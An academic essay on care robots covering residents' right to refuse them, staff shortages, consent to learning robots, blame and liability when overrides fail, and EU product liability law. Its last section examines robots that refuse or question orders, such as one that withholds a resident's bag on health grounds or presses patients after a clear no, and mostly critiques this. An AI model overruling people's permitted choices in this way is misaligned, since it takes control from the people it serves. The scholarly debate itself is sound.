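The law on refusing treatment mainly protects people from those who care for them, but pressure to accept a robot could also come from whoever pays for the care. In *Legal aspects of service robotics*, Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2012) ask how far a state could make the use of robots mandatory. They expect this to happen more readily in areas such as health care, where the state already intervenes heavily. They also ask how far the law must still respect someone's wish not to use a robot if robots relieve the public health system, but they settle neither question.

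People who want the person cared for to have the last word would reject a law ordering capable adults to let a robot wash them, because such a law would use their bodies to save public money. But a state or insurer would hardly need that law, since it could pay for the robot and stop paying for the care worker. Everyone would still have the legal right to refuse the robot, but only people who could pay for a care worker themselves would be able to use that right.

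Financial pressure of this kind has a precedent. German benefit agencies can cut certain benefits if a claimant refuses medical treatment that would probably help, unless the treatment is very painful or seriously invasive. Being lifted by a robot is not medical treatment, so this rule probably does not apply to it. Still, the rule shows that German legislators consider some financial pressure compatible with the right to refuse.

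Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann contrast a rule that binds everyone with one that lets individuals choose their own aims or at least opt out. An opt-out would be enough to give residents the last word on a robot that delivers laundry. It seems too weak for one that lifts or washes people, because the home would treat a resident's silence as agreement. The home should have to wait for residents to expressly agree before a robot has close physical contact with them.

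Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann also ask to what extent final control must remain with the user. In a care home, the "user" could be the resident or the care worker holding the tablet. The two scholars also leave open who legally provides the robot's service, which might be the person receiving it, whoever switched it on, or the health insurer that paid. The case for giving the resident the last word doesn't depend on the answer, because neither owning a robot nor paying for it gives anyone authority over the resident's body.

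The veto also cannot stop an insurer from taking back a robot that the person wants to keep. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann ask who decides, in an insurance-based health system, when a robot's service ends. A man who can get out of bed only with his robot may need protection against losing it far more than a right to refuse it. They also note that if legislators make no rule, private parties will decide. In a care home, that would mostly be the management.

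### When nobody else can come

A veto does little for a woman who won't be washed at all if she refuses the robot. Carers have long been scarce. Decker's 2008 article cited a German welfare organisation's estimate that Germany lacked 40,000 caregivers in 2004. Li cites a report for the International Council of Nurses that put the worldwide shortage of nurses at 5.9 million in 2020. Technology and Society's *Taking Care With Caregiving Robots* argues that robots may never care for people as well as humans can, but that high demand and low supply may make them "good enough".

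Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy, which means making one's own choices and acting on them, from independence, which means being able to do so without relying on other people's help, consent or money. Someone may freely choose to be a sailor and still need a shipping company to hire him. Likewise, a resident's refusal can be fully her own even though she needs another person to wash her. If nobody comes, the home has obeyed her veto but still failed to care for her.

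The natural reply is that the veto must come with a duty to provide basic care another way. This need not take much staff time if few people refuse. Imagine a home with 40 residents who each need two transfers a day, with each transfer taking two care workers ten minutes. If four residents refuse the robot, their transfers take 2 hours and 40 minutes of staff time a day, rising to more than 13 hours if half the residents refuse. The home could probably cover the smaller amount with the time the robot saves on everyone else, but the larger amount would remove much of the reason for buying the robot.

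A home can therefore meet this duty only if it keeps enough staff, which is also a sensible precaution in case the robots fail. The nursing home in Suzhou could abandon its toileting robot because it still had caregivers to do the work. A home that had already dismissed its caregivers would have had to keep using a machine that hurt people, even if the residents objected.

### Consent to a robot that learns

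Consent given in January may not cover what the robot does in June, because learning robots acquire new abilities while in operation, as Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, explains. The Care-O-bot, for example, can learn that its user gets up at nine instead of seven and have her morning drink ready at the right time. Few people would want to be asked for consent again over that. A resident would have more reason to want to be asked if a lifting robot learned to grip her under the thighs instead of the knees.

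Supporters of the veto can reply that consent always covers a range of actions. A resident who lets a care worker wash her does not approve each movement, and she expects him to get better at it. The home could tell her at the start what the robot may learn, and ask for her consent again before the robot takes on a new kind of task, touches another part of her body or collects a new kind of data. A control system like Qin and colleagues' could block a new skill until she agreed.

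That works less well for a policy that performs a whole transfer as one movement, because the robot's grip can change without any new skill appearing. The home would then need to set limits it can measure, such as how hard the robot may press and which parts of the body it may hold. If further training moved the robot outside those limits, it would have to stop lifting her until she agreed to the change.

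She would still need to understand what she was agreeing to. Beierling, Richter and colleagues write in *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2024) that robots' behaviour is not always clear to most lay users, especially when something goes wrong. More explanation can help, but Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann warn that people often cannot process much information in the time available. They also suggest that making a robot easier to understand may make it less adaptable. A home that takes consent seriously might therefore choose a robot that learns less and accept that it will fit each resident's habits less closely.

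### Other residents and the care worker's back

The case for giving the person cared for the last word is strongest when that person lives alone with one robot, the situation Sorell and Draper had in mind. In a care home, a resident may refuse a robot that the person in the next bed relies on at night. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann ask how legislation should deal with such shared use by people with different needs and interests.

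Kant's formula requires treating a roommate as an end too, so it does not automatically favour the person who refuses. It would be reasonable to give each resident the last word on what a robot does to her body and in her private room. In a lounge or shared bedroom, she could insist that it keep away from her and not record her, but she could not ban it for everyone. If the robot cannot work in a shared bedroom without filming her, the home may have to offer one of the roommates another room.

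Care workers also have a stake in a resident's refusal. Li argues that the debate has concentrated on the autonomy of older people and overlooked that of their caregivers. A resident who rejects the lifting robot may be asking two people to risk their backs, and they too should not be treated merely as means. England's High Court faced a similar problem with hoists in a 2003 case about two severely disabled sisters in East Sussex. It weighed the sisters' dignity against their carers' safety and gave neither automatic priority. A resident can refuse the robot, but she cannot oblige a care worker to lift her by hand when that would be dangerous. The home might then have to offer her an ordinary hoist, operated by a care worker.

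## Whether an override keeps humans responsible or only shifts blame to them

An operational override protects the person a robot is holding, but it can also expose whoever could have used it to blame. If a robot breaks a resident's arm while a care worker has a stop button in her pocket, people will ask why she didn't press it. Some philosophers and engineers think this is right, because if nobody can stop a machine, nobody seems to be answerable for what it does. Others reply that a worker with a stop button often has little power over the robot but gets most of the blame when something goes wrong.

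Being responsible for an accident can mean deserving blame, owing the resident an explanation, having a duty to prevent the next accident, or having to pay for the last one. One of these can apply without the others. For example, a care home's insurer can pay for a broken arm even if nobody deserves blame for it.

### No responsibility without control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

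Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with ways of walking, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The parents didn't choose the gallop and the manufacturer didn't program it. In his view, neither had enough control for anyone to blame them fairly, and he calls this the responsibility gap. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all such errors before delivery, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some.

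An override gives some control back to a person, but Matthias doubts that human supervision can always work. It fails when the machine has more information than its supervisor or acts too quickly, and sometimes it is too expensive. He gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He remarks that anyone who could put an expert beside every such machine would not need the machine. A care home that buys robots because it cannot find enough night staff has much the same problem.

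The size of the gap depends on when the robot learns. The lifting robot AIREC learned its policy in simulation. If a manufacturer fixes such a policy before selling the robot, it can test exactly what the care home will use, so it has far more control than the maker of the galloping dog. Matthias's argument fits better if the robot keeps learning in the resident's bedroom. Even then, the manufacturer chose to sell a robot that keeps learning, and it could have limited what the robot may learn. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, although it may be the most important one for an injured resident.

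*Robotik* had tried to prevent such a gap three years earlier by demanding transparent, predictable and responsive robots, so that humans could take responsibility for them. A care worker who cannot see that a robot is about to turn a resident in bed cannot object beforehand. If she can see it but the robot sometimes rolls people in an unexpected direction, she may still object too late. Even a timely objection is useless if the robot ignores it. An override makes the robot more responsive, but not more transparent or predictable.

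### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier might only press a button whenever a light came on, and so take part in an attack without any real control over it.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A robot that turns people in bed should stop because a woman is in pain and carry on if she is only talking in her sleep. A robot that gets this right in most cases still fails the condition if it relies on the wrong feature. Researchers once found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A care robot might similarly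 seem to respond to pain when it is only responding to loud voices, and so ignore someone who whimpers.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a robot's engineers know that it tightens its grip when a resident struggles, but they assume that supervising it is the care home's responsibility. The night carer knows that she will have to answer for whatever happens on her shift, but she thinks the robot lets go when someone struggles. None of them has both kinds of understanding, so the robot is outside meaningful human control even if its stop button works.

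The two conditions also allow control without a button. People can be in control of a robot through careful design and sensible limits on its use, without watching every movement. An override can contribute to this control, for instance by letting the robot respond to a reason that its sensors missed, but doesn't guarantee control.

One weakness is that the conditions do not specify whose reasons the robot should respond to. A robot could carry out a manager's wish to have every resident turned in bed by three o'clock and ignore a resident who objects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad aims. To give a resident the last word, the conditions would also have to count that person's refusal among the reasons the robot must respond to.

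### The driver who does not brake

In *Help, hope, and hype* (2017), Clausen, Fetz and colleagues discuss robotic hands and other devices that paralysed people control with brain signals. The device performs part of the movement by itself, so it can be hard to tell whether the person or the machine caused an action. Clausen and colleagues propose that every semi-autonomous system include some form of veto control. In one existing system, users can override the robotic hand by moving their eyes.

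Clausen and colleagues add that a person who has such a veto could be liable for failing to use it, much as a driver may be liable for failing to brake. They say a user could also be at fault without a veto. For example, picking up a baby with a robotic hand that is hard to control may be negligent even if the user can do nothing once the hand starts to squeeze. They compare this user to a driver who knowingly neglects his epilepsy medication and then injures someone during a seizure, because the driver was still in control when he decided to drive.

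This second idea narrows Matthias's gap by placing responsibility with somebody who did have control at an earlier moment. In a care home, that person may well be a manager. If she puts one carer in charge of eight lifting robots at night, and two of them will foreseeably need attention at the same time, she made the risky choice when she drew up the rota.

Clausen and colleagues argue that whether people can use such a system safely and legally depends on how reliable the veto signal is and when it can reduce the risk. They suggest a device that continuously records the system's data, so that courts can tell a malfunction from misuse. They also admit that the recording invades privacy and arguably discriminates against disabled users, since nobody collects such data from people who use their own hands.

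The comparison with drivers is less helpful in a care home. A night carer may be responsible for several robots in rooms she cannot see and may press a stop button twice a year, whereas a driver has a licence, watches one road and brakes every day. Traffic law also does not make compensation depend on proving that the driver was at fault. In Germany, a car's keeper is generally liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody drove badly, and insurance is compulsory. The comparison therefore gives lawmakers as much reason to require care homes to carry insurance as to blame the carer.

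Another problem arises when the resident herself holds the veto. Clausen and colleagues considered a user whose robotic hand injures someone else. If a care robot hurts a resident who could have said "stop", blaming her for her silence would turn her right to refuse into a duty to supervise the robot, and she could lose compensation for failing to do so. She has a veto because the robot is acting on her body, and that reason does not support such a duty. She may stay silent because she is frightened or doesn't want to bother the staff, and neither reason means that she accepted the risk of injury.

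### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the display, and the managers had ignored a recurring filter problem. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors.

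Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly young pilots who were more used to monitoring an aircraft than to flying one by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and turned off the stall warning. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft.

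Elish's point about certification is the most relevant to care robots. An autopilot officially works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes a crash, the autopilot has still met that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A robot manufacturer could achieve something similar simply by writing in the manual that staff must supervise every transfer and be ready to stop it. If an accident then happened, it would look as though staff had caused it by not pressing the stop button.

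Blaming the human is sometimes fair. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had a working brake but was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She probably deserved some of the blame. It is harder to see why only she was prosecuted, since Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that usually needed no help.

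Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. From its display, it appeared that the machine had not delivered the dose, so some technicians gave it again. The press and the courts focused on the software and the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known what was happening, and because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known.

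If the technicians had had a warning light and a stop button, people might have blamed them instead, even if the light was unreliable and the button worked too late to help. An override that gives a worker slightly more information and power may increase the blame she receives by more than her added control justifies.

Elish bases the argument on a few famous accidents, however, and does not estimate how often people blame the wrong person. The article covers public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. Elish does not oppose automation as such, and notes that it has made flying considerably safer.

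### Nurses and carers

Elish does not discuss nurses or carers, but others have applied the idea to health care. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) lists the frontline clinician, along with the safety driver and the remote operator, among the people closest to an accident but often not the most culpable. It distinguishes the moral crumple zone from a "liability sink", the person who bears legal liability because she is the easiest to sue. It also suggests asking whether too much was expected of her or her duties conflicted. That seems a good question to ask about a night carer who is told to answer every alert immediately and never to leave a resident alone on the toilet.

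*Cared for But Not Cared About?* (Kimani, 2026) makes the related complaint that hospitals expect nurses to supply the judgement and accountability that AI systems lack, although nurses have little say in how these systems are designed, bought or introduced. The paper is mainly about software that comforts people, such as a chatbot that calms an anxious student. A robot that breaks someone's arm fails more visibly, but nurses probably have just as little say in choosing it.

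According to *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, the responsible use of AI in a clinic "lies squarely with the human actor", meaning the nurse, because current systems have no human sense of responsibility. That reason is sound, but it shows only that some human, rather than the robot, must be responsible. That person could equally be the manager who bought the robot or the engineer who set its force limits.

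Carers seem to want both responsibility and protection from blame. Participants in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* said that responsibility for decisions about patients' health should always rest with caregivers, and one wanted staff to be able to intervene when a robot helps a patient into bed. But in the discussion of robots that deliver supplies, someone asked, "Who takes the blame?" These wishes are compatible if carers accept responsibility only when they are given the power to go with it. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* lists gaps in the responsibility structure among the hazards scholars have raised, but it is a review of arguments and cannot show how often such gaps occur.

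### Would a carer be better off without a button?

Defenders of human control can reply that Elish's argument counts only against bad overrides. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, a carer who has a button but doesn't understand the robot was never in control, so blaming her is a mistake. Taking the button away might not help her, since people could still ask why she didn't unplug the robot, and it would make the resident less safe.

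Elish's supporters can answer that after an accident, most people see a button and a person who didn't press it, and do not consult a philosophical account of control. A button also costs far less than a second night carer, so a manufacturer and a care home may both be content with an override that works in theory but not in practice. They could even produce the carer's signature on a training sheet as evidence of her understanding.

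Both sides object to an override that the carer cannot use effectively, and neither gives a reason to deny the resident a way to stop the robot. They differ mainly over whom to examine first when something goes wrong. Comparing the carer to a driver suggests starting with her, because she held the button, while Elish's cases suggest starting with the people who decided what she would have to do with it. In a care home, the second approach seems fairer, because the manager and the manufacturer know in advance how many robots one person will supervise and can change that number. Research on attention also gives them reason to expect that she will miss something.

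Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. She loses this protection if she fails to take over after the car has signalled her to do so and she has had enough time to respond. Care workers currently have no such rule, but a similar one could make a carer answerable for an unused stop button only if she received a clear alert and was free to act on it.

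### What *Robotik* proposed on liability

*Robotik* separately recommended that the robot's owner, such as a care home, should in principle be liable for compensation only if the owner or the owner's assistants were at fault, for example because they organised, operated or maintained the robot badly. It said the manufacturer should be liable under product liability law for errors in design, production and instructions.

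Fault is difficult to prove when the evidence is inside a robot. *Robotik* therefore proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that the care home would have to show that it had run the robot properly. An injured resident would not have to show exactly how the robot had hurt her, only that the injury was typical of the suspected cause. *Robotik* predicted that courts would make claims easier in this way within existing law, and it also suggested insurance for robots modelled on ordinary liability insurance.

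This fits the view that people should answer only for what they control. But the resident bears the loss herself if the care home did everything right and the robot had no defect. Dreier and Spiecker genannt Döhmann list lawmakers' other options, including strict liability, which requires no fault, and compulsory insurance. They also warn that liability law can protect the status quo, because it may require proof that new technology is superior to existing standards. For example, a care home is more likely to have to justify its choice of equipment if a robot hurts someone than if a hoist does.

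In 2020, the European Parliament went further than *Robotik* and called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission included neither in the liability rules it proposed two years later.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older robots, even if the accident happens later. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product, whether or not it was at fault. The responsibility gap Matthias describes is therefore narrower for legal liability than for moral blame. The maker of the galloping dog may owe the child's family compensation even if it did not control the gallop and deserves no blame.

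The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as a remote server that plans a robot's movements. A company that supplies such software can be liable in addition to the robot's manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot remains liable for the robot.

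A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the particular needs of the people it is meant for and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the robot's software cannot escape liability merely because the fault arrived with a later update, or because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, though member states may restrict that defence.

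The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
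- The robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. This resembles the help that *Robotik* called for on behalf of injured people, except that it applies to claims against the manufacturer rather than the robot's owner.

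Under an older rule that still applies, a manufacturer owes an injured person full compensation even if a defect and a third party's mistake together caused the injury. A carer's failure to press stop therefore does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective robot owes the resident, although the resident's own fault can.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of an entirely new Product Liability Act in September 2025. National lawmakers have little room to vary the main rules, which are meant to be the same across the EU. The UK, having left the EU, keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the older directive.

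A second proposal, the Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with claims against care homes. It dealt with people and companies whose fault in supplying or using AI caused harm. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases they would have presumed that a breach of duty led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still determines whether a resident gets any help in proving a care home's fault.

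### A night carer ignores an alert

Suppose a German care home uses a robot that turns residents in bed at night to prevent bedsores. The manufacturer placed it on the market in January 2027. At ten past three, it starts to turn an 84-year-old woman whose arm is caught against the bed rail. The robot sends an alert, "resistance detected", with a stop button to the tablet of the only carer on duty. The carer is helping a man who has fallen in his bathroom. The robot has already sent 19 such alerts that night, all of them harmless. She glances at the screen and keeps helping him, and the robot breaks the woman's arm.

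The carer is liable if she was negligent, which depends on what a reasonably careful carer would have done in her place. Having a button to press does not by itself decide this. Pressing it would have taken a second, and stopping would have been safe because the mattress was carrying the woman's weight. But the carer had good reason to think that this alert was false too, and an injured man needed her.

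Even if a court finds an employed carer negligent, she will probably not pay much of the damages herself. German labour courts make employers bear the cost of an employee's slight negligence and share the cost of ordinary negligence. An employee usually has to pay most or all of the damages only if she was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The "liability sink" is a greater danger for a self-employed carer, or for a daughter who supervises the robot at home, because neither has an employer to cover her. But negligently injuring someone is also a crime in Germany, and an employer cannot stand trial in a carer's place. She could lose her job too. If an employed carer becomes a moral crumple zone, it will probably be through prosecution or dismissal rather than damages.

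The care home is liable under its contract with the resident for the carer's negligence. It may also be at fault itself for leaving one person in charge at night or for doing nothing about the false alerts. It can be liable for these failures even if the carer did nothing wrong.

Normally, the resident would have to prove that the home breached its duty. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a resident's fall in a care home does not by itself show that the staff breached their duties. Courts are stricter with the home when a resident is harmed while staff are moving her, because the home should have that situation fully under control. The stricter approach seems to apply to a robot turning a sleeping woman on the home's behalf. If courts agree, the home will have to show that it was not at fault, which is roughly what *Robotik* recommended.

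The manufacturer will say that its robot worked because it detected the resistance, sent the alert and offered a stop button. The resident can reply that a robot for frail people should stop by itself when it meets resistance and ask afterwards whether to continue. She can also argue that 19 false alerts in one night had made the twentieth useless. The directive's preamble supports this argument because it lists a machine user's lack of concentration as behaviour that manufacturers should foresee. If the court finds a defect, the manufacturer owes her full compensation despite the carer's mistake. It may then try to recover part of the money from the care home. If both are liable, the resident can claim the whole sum from either, but only once.

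The resident was asleep, so nobody can reasonably blame her for staying silent. If she had been awake with her own stop button, a court could reduce her compensation because she didn't use it. But it should be slow to do so, because she may have been confused by the pain or have trusted the staff to come, and the manufacturer sold the robot for people like her. A resident who deliberately covers the robot's sensors after staff have explained the danger has a weaker claim.

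If the override is missing, the carer cannot be at fault for failing to press it, though someone may still ask why she didn't go to the room. The liability of the manufacturer and the care home depends on why it is missing. If the manufacturer left out a stop function that product safety law requires, the court must presume that the robot was defective. If the care home disabled the function because the alerts were a nuisance, the home is the more obvious defendant, although the manufacturer may have to explain why they were so annoying.

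If the carer presses the stop button and the robot carries on, she has done all that could be expected of her, unless she also had time to reach the bed. A stop button that does nothing is an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The manufacturer might show that the home had neglected maintenance or that the home's wireless network was down. But if the stop command could reach the robot only through that network, the resident could argue that the design was defective.

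A stop button can also work as designed and still hurt someone, for instance if a carer presses it while the robot is lifting a person and the arms lose power. The carer should not be liable for using the button for its apparent purpose. The manufacturer would have to explain why stopping did not lead to a safe state, and the care home would have to say whether it had told her when not to press the button.

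In all these versions, the carer's legal position is worst when the override works and she doesn't use it. Night staff would therefore have good reason to refuse responsibility for a stop button until the home limits the number of robots and false alerts. The home should agree to those limits instead of removing the button, because the resident still needs it.

Much would depend on the robot's log. Clausen and colleagues wanted a recorder to distinguish malfunctions from misuse, but this accident may be neither, since the robot worked as designed and the carer used it as the home had told her to. A log that recorded only "03:10, alert sent, no response" would make her look careless. To judge her fairly, a court would also need to know about the 19 earlier alerts, the number of robots she was supervising and the call from the man in the bathroom. The care home and the manufacturer decide what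 the robot records, so they should agree on the contents of the log before the first night shift.

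## The case for robots that may refuse or question an order

A stop button gives control to whoever presses it, and that person may be wrong. A visitor might press it out of curiosity, or a care worker in a hurry might tell the robot to perform a lift that would hurt someone. Several roboticists and philosophers therefore argue that robots should not always obey. The best argument against an absolute veto, under which any person's refusal or "stop" always prevails, is that it makes the robot's safety depend on the judgment of the person commanding it. A robot that acts only on commands is also little help to someone who lives alone and has fainted.

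### Refusing, questioning and carrying on

People use the word "disobedience" for three different things. A robot may refuse to start an action, for example when a care worker orders it to lift a resident whose hip is broken. It may question the order before obeying, by asking whether a nurse has examined the hip. Or it may keep lifting after the resident says "stop".

A veto can only block an action, so a robot that refuses to start something does not override anyone's veto. A robot that questions an order to act only delays the action. But a robot that carries on after a "stop" does defeat the veto, even if it continues only while questioning the order.

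Most authors who defend robot disobedience defend only refusing or questioning an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot check whether a command is feasible, safe, and consistent with legal and ethical norms, and whether something else matters more. If a patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, the robot should refuse. It must give its reasons, and the user can sometimes insist.

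| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot do it | Making a sandwich when there is no food in the house | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgical approach that the robot considers too risky | Yes |
| Danger to others | A movement that could injure workers near an industrial robot | No |
| Damage to the robot | Driving a robot taxi off-road | Only in an emergency |
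| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | An illegal U-turn, or sending phishing emails | Yes |
| Inefficient | Cleaning a floor that another robot is due to clean | Only in an emergency |

The rule on danger to the user is hard to apply in care, because the person giving the order is often not the person at risk. Even in the surgical example, the surgeon gives the order but the patient bears the risk. A care worker who could insist on a lift that the robot had refused as unsafe would be accepting a risk to someone else. Slavkovik and colleagues are also not quite consistent about this rule. They say elsewhere that nobody should be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its blind owner in front of a car, although the danger there is to the user. It also seems odd to let a user insist on phishing emails but not on endangering a bystander, since the recipients of the emails have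 not agreed to the harm either.

Anyone who insists on an order must show their authority to do so and accept liability. In a care home, that could create another moral crumple zone. A carer with three residents waiting may well tap "I accept responsibility" just to get the robot moving.

Almost all of these examples concern orders to do something. One exception is a driverless car that refuses an operational override: it will not let a person take over at night, because human drivers have had too many accidents then. The rule on danger to others might also justify ignoring some stop commands. The patient who wanted water should not be able to halt the robot while it helps the patient in cardiac arrest. Defenders of the care recipient's last word can accept this, because her veto covers only what a robot does to her.

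### Intelligent disobedience and Mohammed's bag

The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. Mirsky and Stone discuss the same idea for robots in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021), and note that most research equates a good assistive robot with a compliant one. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a remotely controlled robot that detects an obstacle its operator does not know about.

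Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, apply the idea to an imaginary resident called Mohammed. He has breathing problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes. The robot works through five steps:

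1. It starts from objectives that always apply, such as protecting Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. It identifies what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he plans to do so. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks this plan against its permanent objectives and finds a conflict, because smoking could make his breathing worse.
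5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It might apologise, explain that it cannot bring the bag, and suggest meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The wording of the refusal matters because a blunt refusal could worsen his depression. If a visitor made the same request, the robot might simply say that the home does not allow smoking.

The comparison with a guide dog is weak here. The dog's owner wants to cross the road safely, and the dog has noticed a car that she cannot see. Mohammed presumably knows what smoking does to his lungs, so the robot is overruling his preference rather than telling him something he doesn't know. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes he shares the goal of staying healthy, although he might choose to smoke if the decision were entirely his. They also admit that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use for entertainment.

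Even if the robot has guessed correctly, a ban on smoking indoors is a much stronger reason to stop Mohammed lighting a cigarette there than to keep his own bag from him. The robot could bring the bag and remind him of the rule. A resident who walks easily could fetch the bag himself, but if Mohammed cannot walk that far, the robot has effectively decided for him. Refusing to start an action leaves the veto intact, but it can still give a robot a lot of control over someone who depends on it.

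To test how people react when a robot refuses an order, Paster and colleagues suggest controlling the robot with a joystick that can include an emergency stop. They do not propose that the robot carry on after a stop.

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, put a similar case to 122 older people, informal carers and professionals in the Netherlands, the UK and France. Marie, 78, needs to walk more so that her leg ulcers heal, but she sends her robot to the kitchen for water. The researchers asked whether the robot could refuse, to make her get up. Participants generally preferred to respect her choice, even a bad one, and some feared that she would become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to bring her the drink.

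Some participants also thought Marie should keep to whatever she had agreed when she accepted the robot. That suggests a better basis for refusal. To help her keep her own resolution, she could ask the robot to turn down her first request for water each morning, as long as she could cancel the arrangement whenever she liked.

### Robots that press patients

Some carers want a robot that does more than refuse. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a study by Moharana and colleagues of informal carers, usually spouses and close relatives, of people with dementia. These carers found it hard to restrict a loved one's freedom. They wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make the person take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy things.

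This wish is understandable, since a woman who argues with her husband about his tablets every evening may have little patience left for anything else. But the robot would be pursuing her aim or the doctor's, so it would not be neutral. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works for the person it is dealing with or for the relatives or medical provider who bought it. The husband might not know the answer. He can still refuse if the robot only reminds him, but if it keeps pressing him after a clear no, it is close to ignoring his veto.

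Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz also propose that robots protect patients from pressure by noticing when other people rush them, blame them or deprive them of agency, and remedying the situation. A robot that did this might have to intervene against the relative who had asked it to be firm.

Withholding help can be acceptable if the patient understands why. Arnold and Scheutz mention a vehicle used in occupational therapy with children. A child may want it to avoid every obstacle automatically, but the therapists want her to learn to steer. Arnold and Scheutz argue that she could understand how the system works and still cooperate with it. The same justification does not extend to a man with advanced dementia, who may not understand why a robot keeps returning with his tablets.

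The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to calculate when a machine should keep trying to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, explains their method, which scores each option from −2 to +2 on respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Suppose a patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and the likely complications are not too serious. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 each for avoiding harm and doing good. Continuing to try to persuade him scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the other two.

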